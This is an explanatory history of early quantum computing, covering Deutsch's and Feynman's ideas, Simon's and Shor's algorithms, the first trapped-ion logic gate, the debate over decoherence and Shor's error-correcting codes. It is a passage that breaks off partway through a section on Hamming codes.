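# How quantum information science was built before quantum computers worked

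## What a quantum computer is, and the field before 1994

Quantum information science studies how to store, send and process information with physical systems that follow quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms. The best-known example is the quantum computer, whose basic operations act on quantum states instead of ordinary zeros and ones. Physicists defined such a machine on paper in the 1980s, computer scientists were writing algorithms for it by the early 1990s, and within a few more years researchers had a theory of how to correct its errors. All of this came long before anyone could build more than fragments of the hardware. From the mid-1990s, US security and science agencies paid for much of the work. The history bears on how much researchers can settle about a technology that does not exist yet, and on what happens to research when agencies with their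 own purposes pay for it. Both questions also come up about the safety of future AI systems.

### Two gates and a cancellation

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum unit of information, is a two-state system (an atom with two energy levels, for instance) that takes two numbers to describe: an amplitude for 0 and an amplitude for 1, written (a, b). If neither is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b², and afterwards the qubit simply holds the value that came up, so nobody can read the amplitudes off a single qubit. So far this looks like a roundabout description of a biased coin. The difference is that amplitudes can be negative. (In general they are complex numbers, and the probability is the squared magnitude.)

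A gate changes the amplitudes without measuring anything. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Start with a definite 0, which is (1, 0). One Hadamard gate gives (1/√2, 1/√2), and a measurement at this point would be a fair coin toss. Now apply the gate again instead of measuring. The qubit can reach each final value by two routes, and the amplitude of a route is the product of the amplitudes of its steps:

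| Value before, between and after the gates | Amplitude |
| --- | --- |
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | −1/2 |

The amplitudes for the routes to 0 add up to 1 and those for the routes to 1 cancel, so the result is always 0, even though one gate alone gives 0 or 1 at random. Physicists call this interference. Two coin tosses can't reproduce it, because probabilities are never negative and so they can't cancel.

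The same example shows what goes wrong in real hardware. Suppose that between the gates a stray photon bounces off the atom in a direction that depends on whether the atom was in state 0 or state 1. Amplitudes cancel only when they lead to exactly the same situation, and the two routes to 1 now end with the photon in different places. Each route therefore contributes a probability of 1/4, so the total probability of 1 is 1/2, as in a coin toss. This happens whether or not anyone looks at the photon. It is an example of decoherence, the loss of quantum information through unwanted interaction with the surroundings.

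Describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so 50 qubits take about 10¹⁵. Most of these joint states are entangled, meaning that neither a list of separate states for the individual qubits nor a probability mixture of such lists can describe them. The simplest example is a pair of qubits with amplitude 1/√2 on each of 00 and 11. Measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two results always agree.

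The popular idea that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once, which is easy to infer from the 2ⁿ amplitudes, is half true. BCS's *David Deutsch*, a profile by the British professional body for computing, comes close to it by describing a machine that calculates on all the inputs in the time an ordinary one needs for a single input. A quantum computer can put its input register into a superposition of every x, run a program for f once, and obtain a state that contains every f(x). But a measurement then returns only one of those values at random, and a laptop can do the same by picking x at random and computing f(x).

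In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the British physicist David Deutsch considered tasks that combine N values of a function f into one result. He proved that a single run can deliver the result with probability at most 1/N, so on average the quantum method is no faster than computing the values one after another. This is because changing one of the N values barely changes the final state, and no quantum operation can make two nearly identical states easier to tell apart.

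Deutsch's example with N = 2 shows where a gain can come from instead. The task is to find out whether f(0) equals f(1). After one run of f, a suitable measurement reports failure half the time. The other half it gives the right answer, without revealing f(0) or f(1), because the amplitudes for the wrong answer cancel as in the table. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On Deutsches, Shors, and Vaziranis* (2007) that Deutsch's method "sucked" as an algorithm, and that a later version succeeds every time but still only halves the work. The later version beats Deutsch's bound, which covers only one way of preparing the state, through better cancellation and not by reading out both values. A quantum algorithm is useful only if the problem has enough structure for the wrong answers to cancel, and most of the skill lies in finding such problems.

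Theorists care little about halving the work; they study how the work grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and in exponential time if it grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which take a millisecond at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years. The two cases are usually called tractable and intractable (Lloyd 1996). Computer scientists also believed that the boundary did not depend on the hardware, because a Turing machine could do in polynomial time whatever any other computer could. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm* (Zierler 2025), Shor, the mathematician whose factoring algorithm would unsettle this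 belief in 1994, says that computer scientists were "absolutely convinced" of it.

### Banknotes, heat and a conference

The field's first proposal was a banknote that nobody could forge, which Stephen Wiesner thought of in the 1960s. The note holds a row of qubits, and the bank sets each one to 0, 1, or the state that the Hadamard gate produces from 0 or 1. The bank keeps a record of these settings. To check the note without damaging it, the bank undoes the Hadamard gate wherever it used one, then measures the qubits. A forger doesn't know which qubits need this step. If he measures a Hadamard-type qubit directly, he gets 0 or 1 with equal probability and destroys the original state. *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* rejected Wiesner's paper, which did not appear until 1983, according to *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, a book chapter that draws on interviews with the pioneers.

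Wiesner's college friend Charles Bennett kept telling people about the idea. More than ten years later he described it to the computer scientist Gilles Brassard at a conference in Puerto Rico, and in 1984 the two published a way to agree on a secret key, now known as BB84. The sender transmits random bits as photons, choosing at random between Wiesner's plain and Hadamard types for each one. The receiver guesses the type of each photon and measures it. They then publicly announce the types, but not the bits, and keep only the bits where the guess was right. An eavesdropper who intercepts a photon also has to guess its type. Half her guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess randomizes the bit, so about a quarter of the kept bits she intercepted will disagree. The sender and receiver can detect this by comparing a sample. BB84 requires only single photons and a way to measure them, so it can be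 used without a quantum computer.

Rolf Landauer had recruited Bennett to IBM in 1972 to work on the heat that computers give off. Landauer had shown in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Bennett answered in 1973 that a computer need not erase anything, because it can run entirely on steps that can be reversed. This hardly mattered for ordinary chips, which gave off roughly a million times more heat than Landauer's minimum for other reasons. But quantum gates have to be reversible, because discarding information into the surroundings leaves a record there that spoils interference. At MIT, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed reversible gates that can be combined to build any digital circuit.

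They did this partly on defence money, so the early field was not entirely unfunded. In November 1978 they added a 20-page project to MIT's proposal to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and DARPA funded it. DARPA is a mission agency, which means it funds research that serves its own task, such as defence or code-breaking, whereas the National Science Foundation supports science in general. The project's title referred to "high-performance submicron digital technologies", meaning better conventional electronics. According to *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, DARPA was then giving the MIT laboratory block grants, and faculty could draw their share with little more than a description of their plans. Some of the money DARPA spent to get faster computers therefore went to people who wondered whether the universe was a computer.

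In May 1981 Fredkin, Landauer and Toffoli held a conference on the physics of computation at Endicott House, an MIT mansion outside Boston. About 50 or 60 people came, and the MIT laboratory, IBM, Xerox, the National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office paid for it. The physicist Richard Feynman, whose name was meant to attract the others, had at first told Fredkin that physics and computers had nothing to do with each other. He changed his mind and gave the talk that most histories take as the start of quantum computing.

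In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) required that a computer simulating a physical system grow only in proportion to the system's size. He ruled out any simulation in which doubling the system would require an exponentially larger computer. The obvious method, storing a number for every possible arrangement of the particles, breaks this rule because R particles that can each sit at any of N points have Nᴿ arrangements. If the particles merely moved by chance, the computer could make random choices as it ran and reproduce the right frequencies without storing the probabilities. Feynman then asked whether this method could also simulate quantum mechanics.

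Feynman's answer was no, and he gave a numerical proof using entangled photons. An atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each meets a crystal that sends it one of two ways. If both crystals are set at the same angle, the photons always go the same way. In a classical machine with separate local parts, the only way to guarantee this is for both photons to carry the same list of results, one for every angle. Results for angles 90° apart are always opposite, so the result must change in at least one of the three 30° steps between them. With the crystals set 30° apart, the photons can therefore go the same way at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum theory predicts cos² 30°, or three-quarters, and experiments confirm this.

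Feynman proposed building the computer itself out of quantum parts. "Nature isn't classical", he said near the end, in a passage reprinted in Los Alamos Science (2002). His argument rules out a local machine that makes random choices, but not an ordinary computer that calculates the quantum probabilities using exponential resources. He did not prove that every classical method needs that much, and nobody has since. He also left open which quantum system could simulate all the others, and he wasn't sure that his own candidate, a lattice of two-state elements, could handle particles such as electrons. R. P. Poplavskii in 1975 and Yuri Manin in 1980 had made the basic observation earlier in the Soviet Union, but no conferences or investment followed there.

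### A machine on paper

Deutsch answered roughly the question that Feynman had left open. Paul Benioff, another guest at Endicott House, had already described a computer in quantum terms, but it was in an ordinary state at the end of each step, and a Turing machine could imitate it perfectly. Feynman's simulator was fully quantum, but programming it meant giving it new physical laws. Deutsch wanted a machine whose laws were the same for every task, so that programming it meant only preparing its initial state. His machine has a finite processor and an unlimited memory of two-state elements. It runs in equal steps, each of which applies the same reversible operation to the processor and one memory element. He showed that one such machine can simulate any other, and any finite quantum system, to any desired accuracy. He also showed that it can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers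 as a Turing machine. The only open question was whether it could be faster, and Deutsch had only the algorithm that Aaronson mocked to suggest that it could.

Deutsch's motive was philosophical. He thought quantum computers made sense only if one accepts many parallel universes. Shor (2022) rejects this view in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, but notes that both Deutsch and Feynman came to the subject by worrying about what quantum mechanics means.

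Very few people took up the subject for most of the next decade. Shor found only a few earlier papers when he went to the Bell Labs library in the early 1990s. A workshop series in Turin began with "a handful of people", and no major meeting followed the one at Endicott House until a workshop in Dallas in October 1992. Nobody in these accounts was paid to build a quantum computer. IBM employed Landauer and Bennett, Bell Labs employed Shor, and most of the others had university posts. Deutsch acknowledged partial support from a National Science Foundation physics grant. The work needed little money, and these people could do it without an application in view because they were employed for other reasons.

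Computer scientists took over the model in 1993. Umesh Vazirani at Berkeley and his student Ethan Bernstein rebuilt Deutsch's machine as a quantum Turing machine to which the standard tools of complexity theory apply. This gave the field an agreed definition of what a quantum computer can do efficiently (the class BQP). They also found the first problem on which a quantum computer beats a classical one by more than any polynomial factor. The problem involves a black box, a program that one may run but not open, and the two computers are compared by how many times they must run it. Shor heard Vazirani speak about the problem at Bell Labs in 1992 and was intrigued, but found it "rather contrived". The field had a mathematical model, and a reason to think it powerful, before any agency had a programme in quantum computing.

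As Aaronson tells the story, Daniel Simon, a postdoc in Montreal, set out to prove that the advantage was an illusion. He found a much stronger example of it instead. In Simon's problem, the black box takes strings of n bits and gives two different strings the same output exactly when they differ by a fixed secret pattern s. If s is 110, then 000 and 110 share an output, and so do 001 and 111. The task is to find s. An ordinary computer must try inputs until two outputs coincide, which takes on the order of 2^(n/2) runs. The quantum algorithm runs the box once on a superposition of all inputs and measures the output, which leaves a superposition of two inputs that differ by s. A Hadamard gate on every qubit then makes half of all strings cancel. With s = 110, the only strings that can still come up are 000, 001, 110 and 111, those whose first two bits match. Each repetition gives one of the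 remaining strings, and somewhat more than n repetitions almost always determine s. For n = 100, the quantum algorithm needs a little over a hundred runs, while an ordinary computer needs about 10¹⁵.

Simon sent the paper to the 1994 Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of the two leading conferences in the field, but the program committee, which included Shor, rejected it. Shor told Zierler that his colleagues saw the paper as an incremental improvement on Bernstein and Vazirani and did not want another "crazy" quantum computing paper. He also told Zierler that he regretted not speaking up, but in his own lecture he recalls arguing for the paper. The rejection delayed publication by only a few months, since the other leading conference published the paper later that year. By then Shor had already used it. He knew that Simon's secret pattern was a kind of period, and that periods also matter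 in the number theory behind public-key codes.

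## Shor's algorithm and the first year after it, 1994–1995

These periods come from repeated multiplication. When the successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four numbers repeat, so the period is 4. For any whole number N and any smaller number a that shares no factor with it, the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on, written aˣ mod N, also repeat with some period r. This period is the first exponent at which the remainder is 1.

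Anyone who knows r can usually factor N. Since aʳ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, N divides aʳ − 1. If r is even, aʳ − 1 is the product of a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1. If N divides neither number alone, each shares a factor with N. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor (gcd) finds that factor quickly, even when the numbers are huge. For N = 15 and a = 7, r/2 is 2, and 7² mod 15 is 4. The factors of 15 are therefore gcd(4 − 1, 15) = 3 and gcd(4 + 1, 15) = 5.

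Some choices of a do not work. For a = 14, the period is 2 and 14 + 1 is a multiple of 15, so the two gcds are 1 and 15. Of the eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with it, six work. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, the full version of Shor's 1994 paper, shows that a random a works at least half the time if N is odd and has two or more different prime factors. Gary Miller had published the reduction from factoring to periods in 1976, but it had not helped anyone factor large numbers, because the period can be nearly as long as N, and writing out the remainders until they repeat is slower than trying divisors.

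### Finding the period

To factor 15, Shor's algorithm uses two groups of qubits, called registers. The first holds the exponent x and must have room for at least 15², or 225, values, so eight qubits, which can represent 256, are enough. The second holds 7ˣ mod 15. A Hadamard gate on each of the first eight qubits produces an equal superposition of all exponents from 0 to 255, and the computer then calculates 7ˣ mod 15 for all of them in one run. To avoid multiplying by 7 up to 255 times, an ordinary computer works out 7, 7², 7⁴, 7⁸ and so on in advance by repeated squaring, and the quantum circuit multiplies together the powers that correspond to a 1 in the binary form of x. Calculating 7ˣ mod 15 is still the slowest step of the algorithm.

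Suppose measuring the second register gives 4. The first register is then in a superposition of the 64 exponents that produce 4 (2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254). Their spacing is the period. But measuring the first register would give only one of these exponents at random, and the second register would probably give a different remainder on the next run, so comparing runs wouldn't help. Simon had faced the same problem and used Hadamard gates to cancel the unwanted strings. Shor needed a transformation that does this for evenly spaced numbers.

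That transformation is the quantum Fourier transform. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they can be pictured as arrows with a length and a direction. The transform turns each x into a superposition of every number c from 0 to 255. The arrows all have the same length, and the one from x to c is rotated by xc/256 of a full turn. For a given c, the arrows from neighbouring exponents, such as 2 and 6, differ by 4c/256 of a turn. If c is 64, this is exactly one turn, so all 64 arrows point the same way and add up. If c is 32, it is half a turn, and neighbours cancel. If c is 1, the arrows are spread evenly round the circle and also cancel. The arrows cancel for every c except 0, 64, 128 and 192, each of which has probability 1/4. The random starting point no longer matters, because it rotates all the arrows for a given c by the same amount.

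Dividing the measured number by 256 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The denominator of 1/4 and 3/4 is the period, 4. The result 1/2 gives 2, which is only a factor of the period, and 0 doesn't help find it. An ordinary computer can check any candidate by raising 7 to that power, and one can run the algorithm again if a result doesn't give the period.

The example is unusually tidy because 4 divides 256. For N = 33 and a = 5, the period is 10 and the first register needs 2,048 values. The likely results are the whole numbers closest to multiples of 204.8. A run might give 614, and 614/2,048 is about 0.2998. The nearest fraction with a denominator below 33 is 3/10, and its denominator is the period. This rounding always works if the result is close enough to a multiple, because with a register of at least N² values only one such fraction is near enough, and a fast classical method finds it. Since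 5⁵ mod 33 is 23, the factors of 33 are gcd(23 − 1, 33) = 11 and gcd(23 + 1, 33) = 3.

The Fourier transform itself needs few gates. On eight qubits it takes 36, and the number grows roughly as half the square of the number of qubits. Deutsch and the IBM mathematician Don Coppersmith found this construction independently. Some of the gates shift phases by extremely small angles, which would be very hard to do accurately, but Coppersmith showed that the algorithm can still factor numbers without those gates.

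### Why RSA depends on slow factoring

With ordinary longhand multiplication, the number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows as the cube of n, the number of bits in N. Faster multiplication methods reduce this to slightly more than the square. The best classical method, the number field sieve, takes about exp(c (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps for a constant c, which grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any fixed power of n. With the standard value of c, about 1.92, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the number of steps by roughly a billion for the sieve and by eight for Shor's algorithm with longhand multiplication.

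The security of RSA, the public-key code that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978, relies on how the sieve's running time grows with the size of the number being factored. The owner of a key picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with an exponent, say 3. Anyone can encrypt the message 5 by computing 5³ mod 33, which is 26. The owner decrypts it with the secret exponent 7 by computing 26⁷ mod 33, which is 5 again. The owner chose 7 because 3 × 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can do the same calculation, find the secret exponent and read the messages.

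If attackers have only classical computers, a longer RSA key can keep messages secure, because each added digit increases the work of breaking the code far more than the work of using it. Lengthening the key stops helping against a working quantum computer, because breaking the code and using it then take amounts of work that grow at similar rates. Shor speculated that, for long enough keys, a faster quantum method of multiplication might make breaking RSA quicker than encrypting with it on a classical computer.

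Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers, which weakens the comparison. The advantage of Shor's algorithm rested on everyone's failure so far to find a fast classical method. Simon's advantage was provable, but it applied only to an artificial black box rather than to a problem that people cared about. Shor pointed out that even if nobody ever builds a quantum computer, any efficient general method for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer could also simulate his algorithm, and would therefore factor large numbers quickly. The failure to break some of the most heavily studied codes in the world now supported Feynman's suspicion that no such simulation method exists.

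### How the news travelled

Shor had started with a different problem, the discrete logarithm, on which other public-key codes depend. Given a prime p and two numbers g and y, the task is to find the exponent r for which gʳ mod p is y. This also involves finding a period, but in two dimensions, because multiplying by g another r times and then dividing by y once changes nothing. He told nobody about the work because he thought it was so unlikely to succeed. He first solved a special case that ordinary computers could already solve, but his method was completely different from the classical one, and he recalls that this encouraged him to continue. He solved the general case when he realized that his Fourier transform didn't need to be exactly as long as the cycle, p − 1, and could be somewhat longer.

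In April 1994 Shor showed the result to a few colleagues at Bell Labs, one of whom, Jeff Lagarias, found a small error that was easy to fix. He then presented it at Henry Landau's seminar. The talk covered only discrete logarithms, but later that week Shor worked out how to factor as well. That weekend Vazirani telephoned to say he had heard that Shor could factor on a quantum computer, which was now true, although the talk had not included it. *It's a weird, weird quantum world* (MIT News, 2023) reports a lecture at MIT that year in which Shor compared the spread of the rumour to the children's game of telephone. The rumour may not have been right purely by luck. No formula converts a method for one problem into a method for the other, but progress on either had usually led to progress on both, so a listener could easily have expected factoring to come next.

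Shor explained the algorithm to Bennett at Columbia University later that month and spoke at Cornell in early May, about a week after being invited. Vazirani presented it in mid-May at the Santa Fe Institute, where Landauer objected that errors would ruin any long quantum computation. Shor circulated drafts before the paper was finished, and he was still answering questions about their mistakes long after he had corrected them. Alexei Kitaev, in Russia, heard about the result, couldn't get the paper, and found his own proof. The paper was not published until November.

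Still, people did not expect a quantum computer soon. For the first few years "everybody was completely convinced that it was not doable", Shor told Zierler. He wrote in his own paper that nobody knew how to build one, and that machines large enough to be interesting might run into fundamental difficulties even if small ones worked. Experimental physicists could judge this best, but most of them had not yet heard of the subject.

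Atomic physicists heard about Shor's algorithm in the summer of 1994 through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has laboratories in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. Daniel Kleppner, an atomic physicist at MIT, had heard Artur Ekert, a postdoc from Oxford, speak there and recommended him to the organizers of the International Conference on Atomic Physics, which met in Boulder. According to NIST (2025), Ekert was amazed at how enthusiastic the atomic physicists were. In Gaithersburg, the NIST physicist Charles Clark organized an August workshop on quantum computing and communication. By NIST's account, he began in late spring, while people were still discussing Shor's result by e-mail. Clark calls it the first major workshop in the field, which is fair if one excludes the small series in Turin and the more general meetings on physics and computation.

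### A computer in a clock laboratory

The theorists Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller heard Ekert speak in Boulder, and Cirac also went to Gaithersburg. Both had earlier spent time at a joint institute of NIST and the University of Colorado. By the end of November they had submitted a design for a quantum computer, which appeared the following May as *Quantum Computations with Cold Trapped Ions* (1995). An ion is an electrically charged atom, so electric fields can hold a row of ions in a vacuum. Each ion is one qubit, with two of its internal states as 0 and 1, and a laser aimed at one ion can change that qubit alone.

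Making two qubits interact is harder. Cirac and Zoller relied on the ions' repulsion of each other, which means that if one moves, they all move. Quantum mechanics allows this shared motion only certain energies. The lowest can serve as a 0 and the next as a 1, which makes the motion an extra qubit that every ion can interact with. A gate on two ions begins with cooling the row until the motion is in its lowest state. A laser pulse then transfers the first ion's qubit to the motion, a second laser carries out a gate between the motion and the second ion, and a final pulse transfers the first qubit back.

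Much of this was routine at NIST's laboratory in Boulder, where David Wineland's group held single ions in traps to build better atomic clocks. Such a clock puts atoms into a superposition of two energy levels and uses the steady rhythm at which the two amplitudes shift relative to each other. It works best when the superposition lasts a long time and the atoms hardly move, because motion shifts the frequency. Wineland's Nobel lecture, *Superposition, Entanglement, and Raising Schrödinger's Cat* (2012), dates the group's work on cooling ions with lasers to 1977, when the institute supported it and the Office of Naval Research provided some seed money. By 1989 the group could bring an ion close to its lowest state of motion in two dimensions. The group also had its own reason to want entanglement. Clocks with only a few ions give a noisy signal, and Wineland and his colleagues had planned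 to reduce the noise by entangling the ions, according to an account NIST put online in 2001.

Monroe, Meekhof and colleagues (1995), in *Demonstration of a Fundamental Quantum Logic Gate*, reported the central step of the Cirac–Zoller scheme. The journal received their paper on 14 July 1995, two months after the proposal came out and less than a year after Ekert's talk. They built a controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit (the target) only if another (the control) is 1. Together with single-qubit gates, it is enough to perform any quantum computation. The gate used a single beryllium ion, not two as popular accounts sometimes suggest. The ion's motion was the control qubit, and a pair of its internal states was the target.

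The gate consisted of three laser pulses. The first and third acted on the target much like the two Hadamard gates in the earlier example. The second drove the ion to another internal level and back, but only in the part of the state where both qubits were 1, which reversed the sign of that part's amplitude. When the control was 0, the third pulse undid the first and the target was unchanged, but when the control was 1, the reversed sign made the other pair of routes cancel, so the target flipped.

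The group prepared each of the four combinations of 0 and 1 in turn, applied the pulses and measured both qubits. The results matched the rule with high probability, but not perfectly. These measurements didn't record the signs of the final amplitudes, so they didn't test the whole gate. In a second experiment, the group varied the laser frequency to check that the interference in the target qubit depended on the control qubit. The gate took about 50 microseconds. The decoherence rate was a few thousand per second, slow enough for one gate but too fast for a long calculation. Monroe and colleagues wrote that a register of two qubits was "not useful for computation".

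The Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office paid for the experiment, and the Army office would soon give grants specifically for quantum computing. By then, the main change in the group's work was its purpose. "The field of quantum information sort of fell in our laps", Christopher Monroe told NIST. Three years after the experiment, Wineland et al. (1998), in *Quantum state manipulation of trapped atomic ions*, described their trapped-ion research as devoted primarily to quantum computation on the Cirac–Zoller plan. Clock research still advanced, and in 2006 Wineland's colleague James Bergquist and others demonstrated a mercury-ion clock with smaller systematic errors than any caesium clock, the type that defines the second.

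Other laboratories, including one at Los Alamos, also turned to ion computers. *The Los Alamos Trapped Ion Quantum Computer Experiment* gives two reasons why the subject had been "essentially academic" until 1994: no quantum algorithm solved an interesting problem, and nobody had thought of realistic hardware. Shor filled the first gap and Cirac and Zoller the second, all within about eight months. But a group could start this quickly only if it already had the traps, the lasers and the people who knew how to use them, and the Boulder group had spent nearly two decades assembling these for another purpose. Nobody demonstrated the complete Cirac–Zoller gate, between two separate ions, until Rainer Blatt's group in Innsbruck did so in 2003.

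## The objection from noise and the threshold theorem, 1994–1998

The 1995 gate in Boulder could have run perhaps ten times before decoherence spoiled its qubits. Factoring a number long enough to matter in cryptography takes about a billion steps. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the chance that N steps all go right is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is about 37% for p = 1/N and about 1 in 20,000 for p = 10/N. A billion-step computation therefore needed an error rate of roughly one in a billion per step. Shor recalls that experimental physicists considered this "absolutely impossible".

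### The case against

Landauer was the best-known critic. At a workshop in Dallas in November 1994, he offered to vaccinate the audience against the "Oxford flu" (Deutsch worked at Oxford), according to Peterson (1995) in *Quantum Bits*. His main point was that an ordinary computer constantly corrects its own errors in a way that a quantum computer could not. If a voltage that should be 1 sags to 0.9, the next circuit pushes it back to 1. But an amplitude of 0.9 may be what the calculation requires, so a quantum circuit has no standard value to restore, and measuring the qubit to check it would destroy the superposition. Small errors would pile up until the computation went off course or even ran backwards. Physics Today's *Quantum information is exciting and important* (2021) reports that Landauer suggested papers on quantum computing carry a disclaimer ending with "probably will not work".

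William Unruh, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, became interested in the subject at the Santa Fe meeting in May 1994 and finished a calculation by June. In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* (1994), he considered only a memory of L qubits, each in contact with warm surroundings, and asked how long a superposition of all its values would last. The answer depends on a time set by the temperature, ħ/k_BT. If the calculation finishes within that time, halving the contact with the surroundings lets the machine handle numbers about twice as long. If the calculation takes longer, better isolation helps very little, because longer numbers also take longer to factor.

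For a 1,000-bit number, Unruh made the optimistic assumption of a million steps. He put the thermal time at about a billionth of a second for a temperature 1 degree above absolute zero, so the computer would have to run at the frequency of light. The formula gives less than a hundredth of that time, so the computer would have to run more than a hundred times faster still. He called this a weak limit, since nothing strictly forbids a longer calculation. He also showed that one can't rerun the program until a run escapes decoherence, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with L.

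Chuang, Laflamme and colleagues, including Shor, were a little more hopeful in *Quantum Computers, Factoring and Decoherence* (1995). Anyone can check a proposed factor by dividing, so a quantum computer that usually gives wrong answers could still be useful. But they too found a limit. If each operation loses a fraction α of the coherence, the machine can efficiently factor only numbers whose natural logarithm is at most about 1/√α. For a 1,000-bit number, α can be no more than about two in a million, and doubling the number of bits makes the requirement four times stricter.

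The most detailed attack came from Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who did closely related experiments in Paris with single atoms and microwaves. Their paper *Quantum Computing* (1996) defined a ratio R, the time a qubit survives divided by the time a gate takes. Without error correction, R has to be about as large as the number of qubits times the number of gates. Factoring a four-bit number takes about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so R must be about 400,000. R grows at least as the cube of the number's length, so a 400-bit number, which is a hundred times longer, requires an R of at least 4 × 10¹¹. With a gate time of a tenth of a millisecond, each qubit would have to survive for at least a year.

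Haroche and Raimond argued that better technology could help only so much, because gate speed and qubit lifetime are linked. The laser in the Boulder gate drives the ion between its two qubit states by way of a short-lived higher level. A stronger laser makes the gate faster, but it also makes the ion more likely to reach the higher level and emit a photon, which destroys the superposition. They calculated that R for this kind of gate can't be much more than 3 million however strong the laser is, which is enough to factor a four-bit number. *Realistic lower bounds for the factorization time of large numbers*, a paper from December 1995, had already used the same link to argue that factoring time would grow much faster with the length of the number than people had assumed.

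### Spreading a qubit without copying it

John von Neumann showed in 1956 how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by keeping several copies of every bit, comparing them continually and outvoting the wrong ones. This seemed hopeless for qubits because, by the no-cloning theorem, no operation can copy an unknown quantum state. For example, a controlled-NOT gate can copy a definite 0 or 1 onto a blank qubit, but if the first qubit is in the state (a, b), the result has amplitude a on 00 and b on 11. Two independent copies would have a² on 00, ab on each of 01 and 10, and b² on 11, which matches only if a or b is zero. Outvoting fails for the same reason, since turning four good copies and a bad one into five good ones requires copying the state.

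At the start of 1995, André Berthiaume, Deutsch and others were working on a scheme in which several quantum computers run the same calculation and nobody has to read the intermediate results. Peterson reported that the scheme was so inefficient that it nearly cancelled a quantum computer's advantage over an ordinary one.

The solution starts from the failed copy. Add a third qubit in the same way, and the state has amplitude a on 000 and b on 111. These three physical qubits now hold one logical qubit, meaning one unit of protected information. Suppose the second physical qubit flips, so that a is on 010 and b on 101. Measuring the three qubits one by one would reveal the error but destroy the superposition. Instead, the computer takes an extra qubit set to 0, applies a controlled-NOT to it from the first qubit and another from the second, and measures only the extra one. It reads 1 if the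 two qubits differ. They differ in 010 and they differ in 101, so the result gives no information about a and b and leaves both amplitudes alone. A second comparison, of qubits 2 and 3, then locates the error:

| Flipped qubit | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | same | same |
| 1 | differ | same |
| 2 | differ | differ |
| 3 | same | differ |

The pair of results, called the syndrome, identifies which qubit the computer should flip back. The correction fails only when at least two qubits flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time if each qubit has a 1% probability of flipping.

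Asher Peres had described this code in 1985 for ordinary calculations on quantum parts, where flips are the only errors that matter. Quantum calculations can also have phase errors, which reverse the sign of b. A phase error on any one of the three qubits turns the encoded state into a on 000 and −b on 111. The qubits still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and with three qubits exposed, it is three times as likely as on a bare qubit. This is serious because phase errors are the usual result of decoherence. The stray photon that ruined the interference in the two-gate example has the same effect on the qubit as reversing the sign at random half the time. Unruh had found that this kind of damage generally happens much faster than flips.

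Shor saw that the Hadamard gate turns phase errors into flips and flips into phase errors. The gate changes 0 into the state (1/√2, 1/√2), written +, and 1 into (1/√2, −1/√2), written −. A phase error changes + into −, just as a flip changes 0 into 1. So if +++ stands for 0 and −−− for 1, comparing the signs in pairs finds a phase error. But this code makes flips three times as likely.

Shor's nine-qubit code uses both. It first encodes the qubit as +++ or −−−, then encodes each of the three qubits in the 000/111 code. Each group of three holds either 000 + 111 or 000 − 111. Two comparisons inside each group find a flipped qubit, and two comparisons between the signs of the groups find a phase error, so eight measurements can locate either kind of error on any one of the nine qubits. If both kinds of error occur on the same qubit, the code corrects them one after the other.

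The code also corrects small errors, providing the restoration that Landauer thought a quantum computer couldn't have. Suppose a gate turns a qubit slightly too far, so that the state now has an amplitude of 0.1 on the version with that qubit flipped. Measuring the syndrome forces the state into one version or the other. With a probability of 99%, the measurement shows no error and the small deviation disappears. With a probability of 1%, it shows a flip, which is now complete, and the computer can undo it. Measurement therefore reduces a continuous range of possible errors to a short list of definite ones.

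Shor submitted the nine-qubit code in May 1995. David DiVincenzo, whose group at IBM was working on a related problem, called it "revelatory" in Physics' *Landmarks—Correcting Quantum Computer Errors*. Nobody had a quantum computer memory to use the code in when Lucent, which by then owned Bell Labs, patented it as *Method for reducing decoherence in quantum computer memory* (1998).

### Better codes

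Repetition is a wasteful way to protect data. Richard Hamming's classical seven-bit code uses three checks. The number of 1s must be even among bits 1, 2, 3 and 4, among bits 1, 2, 5 and 6, and among bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each bit belongs to a different combination of these groups, so the failed checks identify the flipped bit. For example, if only the second check fails, the error is in bit 6.

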